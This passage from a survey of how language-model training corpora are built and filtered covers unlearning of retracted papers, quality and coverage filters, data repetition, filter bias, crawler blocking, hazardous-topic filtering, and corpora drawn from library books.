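If the training data is split into 20 parts, with a separate model trained on each, removing one document affects 5% of the parts. Removing ten affects 40% on average, and removing a hundred affects over 99%. Developers could reduce these percentages by putting the documents most likely to be withdrawn in the same part. But each model would still train on only a twentieth of the data, which is a serious handicap because a language model needs a very large corpus to become fluent and learn rare facts.

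#### Approximate unlearning

Approximate unlearning adjusts the finished model instead of retraining it. In a common method called gradient difference, the developer supplies questions and answers that the model should forget, along with others that it should keep. If p(a | q) is the probability that the model gives answer *a* to question *q*, further training tries to minimise

average of log p(a | q) over the forget set − λ × average of log p(a | q) over the keep set

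This makes the unwanted answers less likely and the others more likely, and λ sets how much weight the answers to be kept receive.

Retracted papers are a good test of these methods because journals publish dated retraction notices. In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) used the Retraction Watch database to find 91 retracted papers in an earlier Dolma corpus. They extracted 141 claims and wrote two sets of questions about the same claims. If unlearning with one set really removes a claim from the model, the model's score on the other set should also fall.

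The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers before and after unlearning for Olmo 3 (7 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (8 billion). Olmo's starting scores are high partly because the researchers used it to check which questions to include. "Preference method" stands for negative preference optimization, which treats the old answers as examples of what the model should not write.

| Model and method | Questions used for unlearning | Other questions on the same claims | Questions on papers they cite | MMLU |
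|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo, gradient difference, first set | 88 to 45 | 85 to 78 | 87 to 86 | 59 to 59 |
| Olmo, gradient difference, second set | 85 to 44 | 88 to 55 | 87 to 68 | 59 to 56 |
| Llama, gradient difference, first set | 85 to 68 | 76 to 75 | 84 to 85 | 65 to 65 |
| Llama, preference method, first set | 85 to 33 | 76 to 13 | 84 to 66 | 65 to 51 |

In the first and third rows, the model got worse at the questions used for unlearning but could still answer most of the others. In the other two rows, the forgetting spread to the rest of the questions and to the cited papers, which the model was supposed to keep. In the last row, general knowledge also fell sharply. Paul and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly suppress particular wordings.

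Forgetting may also be temporary. Matlin and colleagues cite evidence that suppressed knowledge can return when a model trains on other, independent facts. They consider unlearning useful for screening ideas about data, but want retraining experiments to confirm the results.

#### Models with removable parts

Developers can also plan for removal before they train. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, describe a model made of modules that different data owners train separately. It works as follows:

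1. The developers train a public model with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of web text.
2. Each data owner copies part of this model and trains the copy on 50 billion tokens of their own data, while the public model stays fixed.
3. The developers join the modules to the public model. A small component called a router decides which modules process each token.
4. To withdraw a dataset, the developers leave out its module, with no further training.

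The researchers tested this with seven datasets standing in for private collections, including news, academic papers and computer code. The combined model averaged 52.4 across 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model alone. When they removed the news module, the model got worse at writing news, but its scores on unrelated tasks hardly changed.

This flexibility comes with a modest loss in performance. A smaller version of the modular model with three added datasets scored 47.8. An ordinary model trained on all the data together scored 46.3 with the same computing and 51.5 with twice as much, which was enough to cover all the same data.

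Developers can remove only whole modules. To remove one retracted paper, they would have to drop the entire academic module or retrain it on 50 billion tokens. They can't remove any of the trillion tokens used to train the public model. If the public text quotes a withdrawn news story, the model may still have learned from the quotation.

Anyone who has already downloaded a module can also keep using it. A module can also contain traces of its owner's text. The researchers gave the model the openings of 10,000 documents from the mathematics dataset and counted how many it continued almost word for word. With the mathematics module in place, the model did so for 0.7% of the documents, compared with 0.1% for a public model that had never trained on them. The researchers recommend that owners of private data use training methods with formal privacy guarantees.

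FlexOlmo therefore suits contracts with publishers or hospitals, where one owner may withdraw a whole collection. It helps much less with errors scattered across many sources.

### Keeping retracted papers with a notice

Libraries rarely try to erase a retracted paper. The US National Library of Medicine keeps the paper's record in its PubMed database, marks it as retracted and links it to the retraction notice. Researchers can still find out what the paper claimed and why the journal withdrew it, and anyone checking older work that cites the paper can see that it was retracted.

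Language models have mostly missed such notices. In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?* (2025), Mike Thelwall and colleagues asked a small ChatGPT model to assess 217 prominent papers that had been retracted or had raised other concerns, 30 times each. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error. When they asked the model about 61 claims from retracted papers, its answers endorsed the claims about two thirds of the time.

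A follow-up study, *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026), gave three open models the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile papers retracted before October 2023, at least nine months before the models' training data ended. The models identified only 12% to 18% of these papers as retracted, and their explanations for those retractions were often wrong. When given full papers that had not been retracted, they wrongly called them retracted in only about 0.1% of their clear answers.

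The models could not have identified retracted papers from the text either. When Thelwall asked them whether published papers contained clear errors in their methods, they reported errors in most of the papers, and one model did so in nearly all. A developer therefore needs the public list of retractions, since a model's assessment of a paper is little help.

Three retracted papers were accidentally included in the comparison set, each with "RETRACTED:" at the start of its title. Given the full text, the models recognised the retraction in eight of nine cases. The sample is tiny, and the notice was in the models' input, so the result doesn't show that they would recall a notice from training when someone asks about the paper's claim without naming the paper.

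Still, adding the retraction notice to the next version of a corpus would take little work. A developer could match papers against the Retraction Watch database and put a notice before the text of each retracted paper, with the date and stated reason. Labelling a paper instead of excluding it would keep it available for questions about the history of its claim. If the paper were excluded, news stories and later articles that repeat the claim would remain, and nothing in the corpus would connect them to the retraction. The developer could also add the notice to those pages, although finding paraphrases of the claim would be much harder than matching titles.

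If a paper is retracted after a model's training has ended, labeling it in the corpus can help only later models. A system that can search could check a retraction database before it cites a paper, and a journal's retraction would then take effect as soon as the database recorded it.

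## What does a corpus lose when it admits only trusted sources?

A developer can label a retracted paper and keep its text, but admitting only trusted sources excludes nearly all of the web, because professional raters have judged only a tiny share of its sites. The excluded text might have improved the model through quantity alone, and it includes subjects and writers rarely found in trusted publications.

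### Selection and censorship

Libraries face the same conflict, and professional guidance for librarians supports both sides. Larson would rather a library's children's non-fiction had too little on a subject than something wrong. Children seldom check a book's date or compare it with other sources, and they assume that anything in the library is true. Many chatbot users are in a similar position because they often get an answer without seeing the pages it is based on.

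The American Library Association's *Diverse and Inclusive Collections* asks for content by and about people from different backgrounds, cultures and viewpoints. A sample policy for academic libraries in the association's *Policies on Selecting Materials on Controversial Topics* aims for the "widest possible range of viewpoints". *Evaluating Library Collections*, also from the association, calls it censorship to pass over a work merely because it might be controversial.

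In *Not Censorship But Selection* (1953), the librarian Lester Asheim tried to explain how a librarian who rejects a book differs from a censor who bans it. He conceded that both use much the same standards, such as the author's sincerity, literary quality and the likely effect on readers. But he argued that a selector looks for reasons to keep the book and will accept some faults for the sake of its strengths, while a censor looks for reasons to reject it and may do so over a single passage.

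A filter's rules can favor excluding pages or keeping them. CuraWeb set a minimum for each of several scores, so one low score was enough to exclude a page. Nemotron-CC gave each page the highest of its three ranks, so one high rank was enough to keep it. If three independent tests each pass half of all pages, requiring a page to pass all three keeps 12.5% of pages, while requiring it to pass at least one keeps 87.5%.

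A list of trusted sources fits poorly with Asheim's idea of selection. He thought a selector should judge a book by its contents, and he associated the censor with questions about the author's nationality, politics and past. Someone who uses an approved list also judges a text by its publisher before reading it. Librarians judge by source too when they consider authority, which is reasonable because they cannot check every fact themselves. But authority is only one of seventeen criteria on the association's list for public libraries, and selecting by approved source leaves out the other sixteen.

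Asheim thought it was a weak defence for librarians to say that they control only their own shelves and that readers can look elsewhere, because in many towns the library was the only real source of books. The defence is also weak for language models, because developers use similar filters, so a page missing from one model's corpus is probably missing from many others.

### What repetition costs

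Suppose a developer has a pool of 100 trillion tokens and enough computing power to train on 10 trillion. If the developer keeps the best 10% of the pool, the model trains on each page once. If the developer keeps the best 1%, the model trains on each page ten times. Both runs use the same computing power, so the stricter filter replaces new text with repeats of better text.

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, made the first large study of this exchange. They trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters. One of their larger models made four passes over 44 billion tokens and finished with a prediction error only 0.5% higher than a model that made one pass over 178 billion. Gains became very small after about 16 passes. They summed this up in a formula for how many new tokens the repeated text is worth:

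equivalent new tokens = U + U × R\* × (1 − e^(−R/R\*))

Here U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R\* is a constant they estimated at about 15. The table applies the formula to the example and to a developer with ten times the computing power to train on the same pool.

| Share of the pool kept | Passes in a 10-trillion-token run | Equivalent new tokens | Passes in a 100-trillion-token run | Equivalent new tokens |
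|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 10 trillion | 10 | 78 trillion |
| 2.5% | 4 | 9.3 trillion | 40 | 37 trillion |
| 1% | 10 | 7.8 trillion | 100 | 16 trillion |
| 0.25% | 40 | 3.7 trillion | 400 | 4 trillion |

In the smaller run, tightening the filter from 10% to 1% loses 22% of the equivalent tokens, so the text it keeps must be roughly 1.3 times as useful per token to make up for the loss. In the larger run, it loses 79%, and the text must be about five times as useful. A threshold that suits one training budget can therefore be far too strict for a bigger one.

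In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) trained models to match images with captions, using a pool of 128 million pairs and a popular filter that keeps about 10% of them. The filtered pairs gave clearly better results in a short training run. Past about 450 million training examples, the unfiltered pool did better, because by then the model trained on the filtered pairs had seen each one about 35 times.

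#### Larger models tolerate less repetition

The 2023 formula assumes that extra passes become useless but never harmful. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models with up to a billion parameters and found that heavy repetition does harm them. Each further pass did more damage than the last, and larger models suffered more. The simplest version of their law adds a penalty to the prediction error:

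penalty = P × R × N / U

where N is the number of parameters and P is a constant that depends on how the developer trains the model. In the example, going from 2.5% of the pool to 1% triples R from 3 to 9 and divides U by 2.5, so the penalty becomes 7.5 times as large.

The law also changes the advice on how to use a small corpus. For 500 million tokens and a fixed amount of computing, the best choice under the 2023 formula was seven passes with a model of 950 million parameters. Under the fullest version of the new law, it was three passes with a model of 2.2 billion parameters. When the researchers trained both, the larger model predicted text better. They also found that using ten times the usual weight decay reduced the penalty by about 70%. Weight decay is a setting that pulls a model's parameters towards zero, which makes the model less likely to memorise its training data.

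Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, tested almost the same choice as the one in the example. They compared ten passes over DCLM's corpus with one pass over the collection from which its filter had chosen the best 10%. Ten passes over the filtered text gave better results at every budget they tried, provided they raised the weight decay. Fresh filtered text was still better than repeated text. A model with 12.6 billion parameters scored 0.550 on a set of 22 tasks after one pass over fresh filtered text, and at best 0.523 after ten passes over a tenth as much. Fang and colleagues expect a looser filter to work better than very heavy repetition when text is much scarcer than computing power.

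A developer can also vary the number of passes by quality, as Dolma 3's builders did. In *InfoLaw*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) at ByteDance compared two blends. One repeated the top 5% of pages about 16 times, and the other repeated them about 10 times and included more lower-scoring text. The two models did equally well early in training, but the one with more repetition finished worse. For a model with 2.5 billion parameters, the best blend they found used the top 5% about ten times, the next 15% about three times, and almost nothing below that. The best number of passes also varies with model size. For a model with 520 million parameters, Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, got better results from eight passes over mathematical text than from sixteen.

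Larson similarly advises children's librarians to prefer several copies of a good, popular book to single copies of many books that nobody reads. But a library's extra copies go to different children, while a model that trains on the same page repeatedly learns less from it each time.

#### Whether the best filter is no filter

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* extends the argument about budgets to models trained for as many passes over the data as helped. The researchers took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions, which kept between 2.1% and 50.4% of the text. They trained models of different sizes on each. With little computing power, the unfiltered sample gave the worst results. With enough training, models of at least 330 million parameters trained on the unfiltered sample were better at predicting web pages, educational pages and synthetic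 textbooks than those trained on any of the filtered versions.

Even pages with their words in random order did surprisingly little harm. The researchers sometimes added several times as much of this text as there was in the original sample. Small models got worse, but a model with 330 million parameters eventually did better with most of these mixtures than with the original sample alone. A shuffled page still shows that "France" and "Paris" tend to occur together. The researchers suggest that bad text doesn't have to interfere with what a large enough model learns from good text, and that such a model can learn from both.

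Nobody has tested whether unfiltered text eventually outperforms filtered text on a full-sized corpus. The larger the pool, the more passes the unfiltered text needed to overtake the filtered text. For a pool of 240 trillion tokens, the researchers project that unfiltered text would overtake one common filter at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, about 2,000 times the estimate they cite for the largest training runs. Nait Saada and colleagues varied the strictness of their own filters across model sizes and lengths of training, and found no clear trend in the best threshold once they allowed for noise. Filtering is therefore still worthwhile, but the case for a very strict filter weakens as compute budgets grow.

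The result also applies more to junk text than to false claims. The researchers expect that a model trained on enough pages naming Copenhagen as the capital of France would learn the wrong capital, but they argue that such pages are rare. When they searched Common Crawl for text on questions from four MMLU subjects, including astronomy and medical genetics, pages that supported the right answer outnumbered pages that contradicted it by at least twelve to one. The search required distinctive keywords, so it may miss subjects where false claims are common.

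### Quality and coverage

Repeating the remaining text can make up for lost quantity, but not for subjects that the filter removed. Some selection methods therefore aim for coverage, the range of subjects and kinds of text in a corpus, instead of quality.

In *How to Train Data-Efficient LLMs*, Sachdeva, Coleman and colleagues (2026) compared 22 methods of selecting training data, some by quality and others by coverage. Their quality method, Ask-LLM, asks a language model whether a passage is informative enough to train on and uses the probability of a "yes" as the passage's score. Their coverage method, Density, favours passages that have few similar passages in the collection. They used each method to select between 10% and 80% of C4, then trained models with 60 million or 800 million parameters, each on 524 billion tokens.

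Coverage methods often matched the results of training on all of C4. Ask-LLM, which selects for quality, exceeded those results even when it kept only 10% of the text and the model trained on that text about 28 times. Across 111 tasks, a model with 800 million parameters trained on the best Ask-LLM selection performed about as well as one with 1.5 billion trained on all of C4. On tests like these, selecting for quality works better than selecting for coverage.

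Most such tests, however, contain few questions about rare facts. Sachdeva and colleagues found that one common type of filter, which removes text that a language model predicts poorly, discards useful writing on niche subjects. One page with a detailed description of an art installation in Manchester scored badly, probably because its combinations of words were unusual. A page of local history could fail for the same reason. The Amazon filter for lasting information had a milder version of the problem, since it improved mathematics and coding but slightly lowered scores on MMLU.

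#### Judging a page by the rest of the collection

Librarians consider what a new book would add to the shelves, which no score based on a single page can show. Ma and colleagues describe a method that does something similar. It compares each page's embedding, the list of numbers that represents its meaning, with those of the pages already chosen:

score(z) = Σ zᵢ² / (σᵢ² + λ)

Each i stands for one direction of meaning, zᵢ is how far the new page points in that direction, and σᵢ² is how common that direction is among the chosen pages. The small constant λ prevents division by zero. If one direction accounts for 10% of the chosen text and another for 0.1%, a page that points only in the rarer direction scores about a hundred times as high as a page that points only in the more common one.

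The team used it to select half of a web crawl and trained a model with 1.1 billion parameters on 60 billion tokens of the selected text. The model averaged 48.2% on seven tests, compared with 47.7% for random selection. A method that picks pages resembling Wikipedia and books averaged 46.9%, worse than random selection, and only 44.8% when it kept 40% of the crawl. The differences are small, but they are a reason to be cautious about choosing web text by its resemblance to the sources people trust most.

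Coverage methods favor unusual text, which includes spam in garbled English. Developers would do better to remove obvious junk first and then choose for variety among what is left.

#### Languages with little text

Most languages have very little text to begin with. Muennighoff and colleagues note that filtering one multilingual web collection would realistically leave about 100 million tokens for Basque, Punjabi or Slovenian. Keeping the top 1% of that would leave a million tokens, less than the length of ten novels. With so little text, a model has to train on it repeatedly. In their experiments with 100 million tokens of English, training a larger model for many passes cut the prediction error by more than half compared with a single pass at the usual model size.

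Some common filters also remove other languages by design. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, an English-language filter kept only 28.2% of the tokens. Even a rule requiring just two common English words, such as "the" and "with", removed half. Someone building a Basque corpus would have to start again from the raw crawl, and would find few professional ratings of Basque sites. Excluding a doubtful source also matters more in Basque than in English, where another page on the same subject is usually available.

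### Whose writing the filters remove

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues examined whose writing a quality filter scores highly. They rebuilt the filter for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, from its published description. It learned to distinguish Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit from random web text, much as DCLM's filter later did with different examples. They ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers, which they could link to official figures on each school and its area.

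Newspapers from larger schools in richer, more educated and more urban areas scored higher. Each factor had a small effect when the researchers held the others constant. The average score rose by one percentage point for any of these differences:

- 14 percentage points more of the county's population living in urban areas
- 17 percentage points more adults with a college degree
- home values twice as high
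- four times as many pupils.

The effects add up. A school in a wholly urban county might have eight times as many pupils as one in a wholly rural county, with home values around it four times as high and 60% of adults in the county holding degrees rather than 20%. The study's equation would then predict that the urban school's newspaper scores about 13 points higher. But these factors explained only 14% of the variation between schools, and the sample included only schools that used a particular website template.

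Subject and style affected the score more. Among opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by about 5 points, and doubling an article's length raised it by 9. A filter like this could exclude many rural and poorer writers without using any information about where they live, because they write about different subjects in a different style.

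Excluding this writing did not make the corpus more accurate. When Gururangan and colleagues ran the filter on about 17,600 professional news articles, they found no significant difference in score between outlets that fact-checkers rated reliable and those rated unreliable. The filter also scored Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays lower than amateur fan fiction.

*AboutMe* (2024) extended the question to websites in general. It used the "about" pages of 10.3 million sites to identify their owners' interests, occupations and locations, and compared what ten filters removed. Some quality filters selected pages largely by subject, and some language filters missed English pages from certain parts of the world.

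Nobody seems to have repeated the school newspaper test with the FineWeb-Edu or DCLM classifier. The FineWeb-Edu classifier probably shares some of the bias, since rewriting chatty pages in the style of an encyclopedia raises their scores. Scoring a million articles to check would take little computing power and wouldn't require training a language model.

A list of trusted publishers might be more accurate than these filters and still have the same bias. Gururangan and colleagues point out that racial minorities made up 37% of the American population in 2018 but 17% of newsroom staff. A corpus that covers a minority community only through established newspapers contains mostly what outsiders wrote about that community.

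### Trusted publishers that block crawlers

Even a developer who wants only reputable sources may be unable to collect them. Site owners can use a file named robots.txt to tell crawlers which pages to avoid. The file has no legal force by itself, but major search engines follow it. *Consent in Crisis*, a 2024 audit of 14,000 web domains by Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, used saved copies of these files to measure how access had changed. It counted a domain's text as restricted if the file completely blocked at least one crawler belonging to an AI developer or a web archive.

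| Text in three corpora (C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma) | Restricted in 2023 | Restricted in April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All domains | About 1% | 5–7% |
| The largest domains | Under 3% | 20–33% |
| News sites among the largest domains | 3% | Nearly 45% |

These figures are now an old baseline. The audit forecast that a further 2 to 4% of all the text would become restricted by April 2025. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers.

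Site owners restrict some crawlers more than others. Among the largest domains in C4, they blocked OpenAI's crawlers from 25.9% of the text, Common Crawl's from 13.3% and Google's search crawler from only 1%. Terms of service restricted more text than robots.txt did, covering 45 to 55% of the text in the three corpora, although most crawlers ignore those terms.

If developers respect websites' blocks on crawlers, their new text will come less from news sites and forums and more from shops and company websites. Pages already in archives stay there, so developers will lose recent reporting first. Propagandists who want to influence AI systems have good reason to let crawlers in. A crawl could therefore become less reliable even if the developer's standards stay the same.

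In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025), Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues trained 1.5-billion-parameter models with and without text from sites that had opted out by January 2025. Leaving the text out made almost no difference to general knowledge, but excluding major biomedical publishers made the models worse in that field. Reliable sources also matter most in medicine, so developers may need to buy licences there instead of relying on whatever the crawl still contains.

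### Leaving out hazardous subjects

Developers sometimes exclude accurate text because its accuracy could cause harm. A correct account of how to make a pathogen more dangerous could help someone build a weapon, even if it appeared in a reputable journal. Some libraries keep sensitive material on a restricted shelf, and readers must ask for it.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the equivalent for pretraining in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They filtered out text that might help someone make biological weapons, using a list of technical terms to find candidates and a small model to judge them. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the filtered text and compared them with one trained on the unfiltered text. Filtering took less than 1% of the total computing power.

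The filtered models did much worse than the ordinary model on questions about the hazardous material, but equally well on unrelated tests. When the researchers tried to teach them the missing knowledge with up to 300 million tokens of text on the subject, the filtered models resisted this far better than models with safeguards added after pretraining. But they could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt, so a system with web search needs other protection.

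General ability probably survived because the filter removed a narrow subject and kept the rest of each source. A developer who excluded every site that had published a hazardous paper would lose most of the modern biology literature.

A biosecurity researcher with a good reason can request papers from a library's restricted shelf, but she can't get them from a model whose training corpus excluded them. A developer could instead train a separate module on the excluded papers, as in FlexOlmo, and give only approved users a model that includes it.

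## How good are models trained on library collections?

Training a model on what librarians have collected is the nearest thing to a direct test of their judgement. Several teams have built corpora partly or wholly from library holdings, and some have trained models on them. The results are hard to interpret because teams that want to publish such a corpus can usually include only out-of-copyright books.

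### A million books from Harvard

*Institutional Books 1.0* (Cargnelutti, Brobston et al., 2025) describes a corpus drawn entirely from a library. The corpus contains 983,004 public-domain volumes, or 242 billion tokens, from the books Google has scanned for Harvard Library since 2006.

Each volume comes with a catalogue record that can include its title, author, date, language, subject, genre and standard identifiers such as the ISBN. The team added each book's copyright status from a database kept by HathiTrust, a non-profit that preserves scanned books for research libraries. Few web pages have comparable information, and a developer could use these fields as ready-made source labels.

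The records have many gaps, though. Harvard's full list has 1,075,899 volumes, including some still in copyright and some with no scans. Only 68% have a usable date, partly because a periodical's dates cover its whole run. About 43% have a subject and 10% have a genre.

The team used a small classifier to fill in the subjects. They trained it on about 87,000 records whose existing headings fitted one of 20 broad Library of Congress classes, using the title, author, year, language and any notes to predict the class. Unlike the model behind Essential-Web's subject codes, this one did not use the text of the book. Its predictions matched the existing headings for 97.8% of 1,000 records held back for testing. Records with no heading may be harder to classify, and no librarian has checked the results volume by volume. By this count, 24% of the collection is language and literature, 13% law, 11%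 science, 3% medicine and under 2% technology.

Scanning also adds errors. Optical character recognition (OCR), the software that turns pictures of pages into text, handles ordinary prose fairly well but reduces tables and sheet music to fragments and leaves page numbers and running heads in the middle of sentences. Cargnelutti and colleagues had a language model label 235,168 lines as paragraph text, headings, page numbers and so on, then trained a much smaller model on the labels. They combined its predictions with simple rules to rejoin broken paragraphs in the five most common languages. The small model agreed with the labels only 71% of the time, and it identified just 7 million page numbers in about 335 million pages. The team published the original text next to the cleaned version and listed 41,366 likely duplicates without deleting them.

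Of the volumes with a usable date, 89% appeared between 1820 and 1920, and only about 3% in 1930 or later. An astronomy book from 1900 lists eight planets, which matches today's count because Pluto was discovered in 1930 and is no longer classed as a planet. The medical books are out of date, and Larson's five-year limit would remove practically all of them.

English accounts for 47% of the volumes, German for 15% and French for 13%. The team's software detected 379 languages in the text, but this is probably too many. For example, it assigned 652 million tokens to Interlingua, an invented language that dates from 1951.

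Cargnelutti and colleagues report no language model trained on these books, so the evidence on performance has to come from other corpora.

### Models trained on openly licensed text

For *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) collected eight terabytes of mostly English text that is in the public domain or openly licensed. It comes from 30 sources, including scientific papers, computer code, government documents and library books. They trained two models with 7 billion parameters, both called Comma, and compared them with earlier models of the same size and amount of training. Qwen3, a slightly larger model with far more training, shows what was possible in 2025.

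| Model | Training tokens | Average of 11 tests | MMLU | HellaSwag | HumanEval (coding) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma | 1 trillion | 54.7 | 42.4 | 62.6 | 36.5 |
| Llama | 1 trillion | 53.4 | 34.8 | 76.2 | 19.9 |
| MPT | 1 trillion | 54.3 | 30.2 | 77.6 | 27.3 |
| Comma | 2 trillion | 57.4 | 49.8 | 64.4 | 44.2 |
| Llama 2 | 2 trillion | 55.8 | 45.8 | 76.2 | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek LLM | 2 trillion | 58.8 | 48.5 | 74.1 | 43.1 |
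| Qwen3 8B | 36 trillion | 71.3 | 77.0 | 77.0 | 94.5 |

Comma's small lead over Llama depends on code. Without the two coding tests, the one-trillion-token Comma averages 58.9 and Llama 59.9. Comma does well on academic knowledge but is clearly behind on HellaSwag, the test of common sense. Kandpal and colleagues suspect that their corpus has too few personal blogs, tutorials and pages about hobbies and sport, which research libraries also seldom collect. The supply of text is limited too, and the team had to repeat some sources up to 16 times for the longer training run.

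Comma is a weak test of library books because old digitised books make up only about 2% of its training mix. The team set each source's share partly by training small trial models on single sources. It used most scientific papers six times, the main collection of pre-1929 books once, and only a quarter of the text from the Library of Congress and the Biodiversity Heritage Library. The old books presumably did poorly in the trials.

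Recent books from peer-reviewed open-access publishers got much more weight. The team used them six times, and they made up 16% of the text in the final stage of training. This weighting may be based more on the team's assumption that its smaller sources were good than on any measurement of their quality.

*Common Corpus* (2025) draws much more heavily on libraries. Its text, about 2 trillion tokens in many languages, includes newspapers from national collections and some 2 million books from the Internet Archive. Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues built a model to correct scanning errors, but it can rewrite the text on badly damaged pages. They also filtered the old books and newspapers for toxic language, since much of what was acceptable 80 or more years ago is offensive now.

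They trained models with 350 million and 1.2 billion parameters and judged them comparable to others of their size. This is fair for grammar, where the larger model scored 0.797 on a multilingual test and Google's Gemma 3 1B scored 0.799. But the larger model scored only 0.526 at choosing the right ending for a story, against Gemma's 0.594, and 0.541 at matching causes with effects, against Gemma's 0.593. Both of these tests offer two options, so guessing would score 0.5.

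Kandpal and colleagues compared the corpora more directly by training identical 1.7-billion-parameter models on 28 billion tokens from each. The model trained on Comma's mix averaged 40.8 on seven tests, against 37.6 for *Common Corpus* and 43.7 for FineWeb, a corpus of ordinary filtered web text. The tests were in English, which put *Common Corpus* at a disadvantage. The Comma model scored slightly higher than the FineWeb model on MMLU (29.5 to 29.1) but much lower on HellaSwag (39.9 to 48.2).

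### What newer books and newspapers add

The Norwegian project Mímir measured what copyrighted books and newspapers contribute to language models. Publishers had demanded compensation if developers used their works, and the culture ministry asked the National Library of Norway for evidence. The library has digitised almost every book in Norwegian and about 85% of the country's newspapers.

*The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) compares models trained on two corpora. The base corpus had 40 billion words from web pages, code, public documents, and books and newspapers that were mostly out of copyright. The extended corpus had 82 billion words, adding copyrighted books and newspapers, along with more foreign text to keep the balance of languages. The researchers trained a model with 7 billion parameters on each corpus for the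 same number of steps, or about three passes over the base corpus and two over the extended one.

They then made nine copies of the base model and trained each a little further on a different part of the copyrighted material. They tested all the models on 28 tasks in Norwegian, such as summarising, translating and answering questions.

| Copyrighted text added | Change in average score |
|---|---|
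| Everything (the extended corpus) | +6.7% |
| Non-fiction books and newspapers | +6.5% |
| Newspapers | +6.4% |
| Books first written in Norwegian, and newspapers | +5.5% |
| Non-fiction books | +3.2% |
| Fiction | −1.4% |

Newspapers helped about twice as much as non-fiction books, although they contained fewer words. Fiction lowered the average but made the models' writing more varied, and de la Rosa and colleagues say they would need new tests to judge its value for creative writing. The copies had about 16% more training than the base model, which may account for some of each gain but would not explain the differences between the copies.

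When the researchers repeated the two main runs starting from Mistral 7B, a finished model trained mostly on English, the advantage of the extended corpus almost disappeared. They suggest that either Mistral had already trained on so much text that more made little difference, or its undisclosed training data already included similar material. If the first explanation is right, published books matter most to developers working in languages with little text.

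The project provides little information about reliability. It combined truthfulness with fairness in one category, and the best model in that category differs between the paper's text and its table.

After seeing the results, some rights-holders wanted to reinterpret the agreements that covered part of the base corpus. The team removed about a billion words of newspapers and trained new models for release, which did about as well as the originals.

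### Age, licence and selection

These experiments vary much more than who chose the text, and the most important difference is the text's age. When Kandpal and colleagues built their corpus, American copyright had expired only on books from before 1929, so an open collection of library books is more authoritative but less up to date. No chatbot wrote any of these books, which is an advantage. But if a model trained on them does badly, the cause could be outdated facts, old-fashioned language or scanning errors, even if the librarians chose well.

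An open licence is not a sign of quality either. The Common Pile includes some 20 million patent documents and two decades of chat logs about the Ubuntu operating system because anyone may copy them. Patents made up over a third of the filtered text, but the team cut them to 4% of the training mix. Most good recent books and newspapers are under copyright, so a corpus limited to open text excludes them.

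Not everything in a library reflects a librarian's choice. Norwegian law requires publishers to deposit their works with the National Library, so Mímir measured the value of professional publishing more than that of library selection. Harvard's librarians did choose their books, but research libraries also keep inaccurate books because scholars study them. Cargnelutti and colleagues warn that their collection contains inaccurate information and should not be treated as a balanced account of any subject.

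Norway would be a good place for a cleaner test. Researchers could train one model on deposited books that many public libraries chose to buy, and another on books that few of them bought. If the two sets matched in year, subject and number of words, any difference between the models would be evidence about librarians' judgement.

### Buying books by the million

A company with enough money can avoid the age limit by buying new books and scanning them. The best-documented case is Anthropic, which develops Claude. In his June 2025 *Order on Fair Use*, Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described how the company downloaded millions of books from pirate sites, and also bought printed books, tore off the bindings and scanned them. Publishers Weekly reports that it bought the books from distributors and retailers and discarded the originals.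 The Authors Guild, which represents writers, says the company bought millions of books and that engineers used the resulting digital library to assemble training data.

Alsup ruled that training on the books and scanning the purchased copies were fair use (Sookman, 2025), but that Anthropic had no right to keep pirated copies in its library. The company later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case.

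More details came out in January 2026, when the court unsealed thousands of pages of documents. Price (2026) cites the *Washington Post* on an internal plan for "Project Panama", which aimed to scan every book in the world by a method that destroys the printed copies. According to the newspaper's podcast, *Post Reports*, the filings show spending of tens of millions of dollars.

There is much less evidence that AI companies are destroying rare books. Fortune (2026) interviewed a Dutch dealer in old and rare books who had received a bulk order by email. Customers in that trade rarely order more than one book that way. The email did not mention AI or explain what the books were for, so it does not show that an AI company was behind the order.

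A plan to scan every book is close to the opposite of a collection policy. It brings in recent books, many of which an editor has checked, and Anthropic could still select from them afterwards. The court noted that the company kept copies in its digital library even after deciding not to train on them, much as a research library keeps little-used books in storage. But outsiders can't inspect the training data, so the programme provides no public evidence of how much such books improve a model.

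Libraries are now trying to provide an alternative. Cohen (2026) reports in *A Major New Grant for a Library-Led Approach to AI and Books* that the Mellon Foundation gave HathiTrust and two partners a five-year, $5 million grant in August 2026. Cohen is dean of Northeastern University's library, one of the partners. The project will use AI to improve catalogue records and scanned text, and will supply books in bulk for noncommercial research, including training specialised language models.

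HathiTrust has 19 million digitised volumes. If they are about as long as Harvard's, they contain roughly 4.7 trillion tokens, not far short of what the larger Olmo 3 model trained on, though many of the volumes will be duplicates. The partners also want to give researchers lawful access to data from books still in copyright. With that data, a team could train models on old and new library books and measure how much the age of the public-domain collections has limited the models trained on them.

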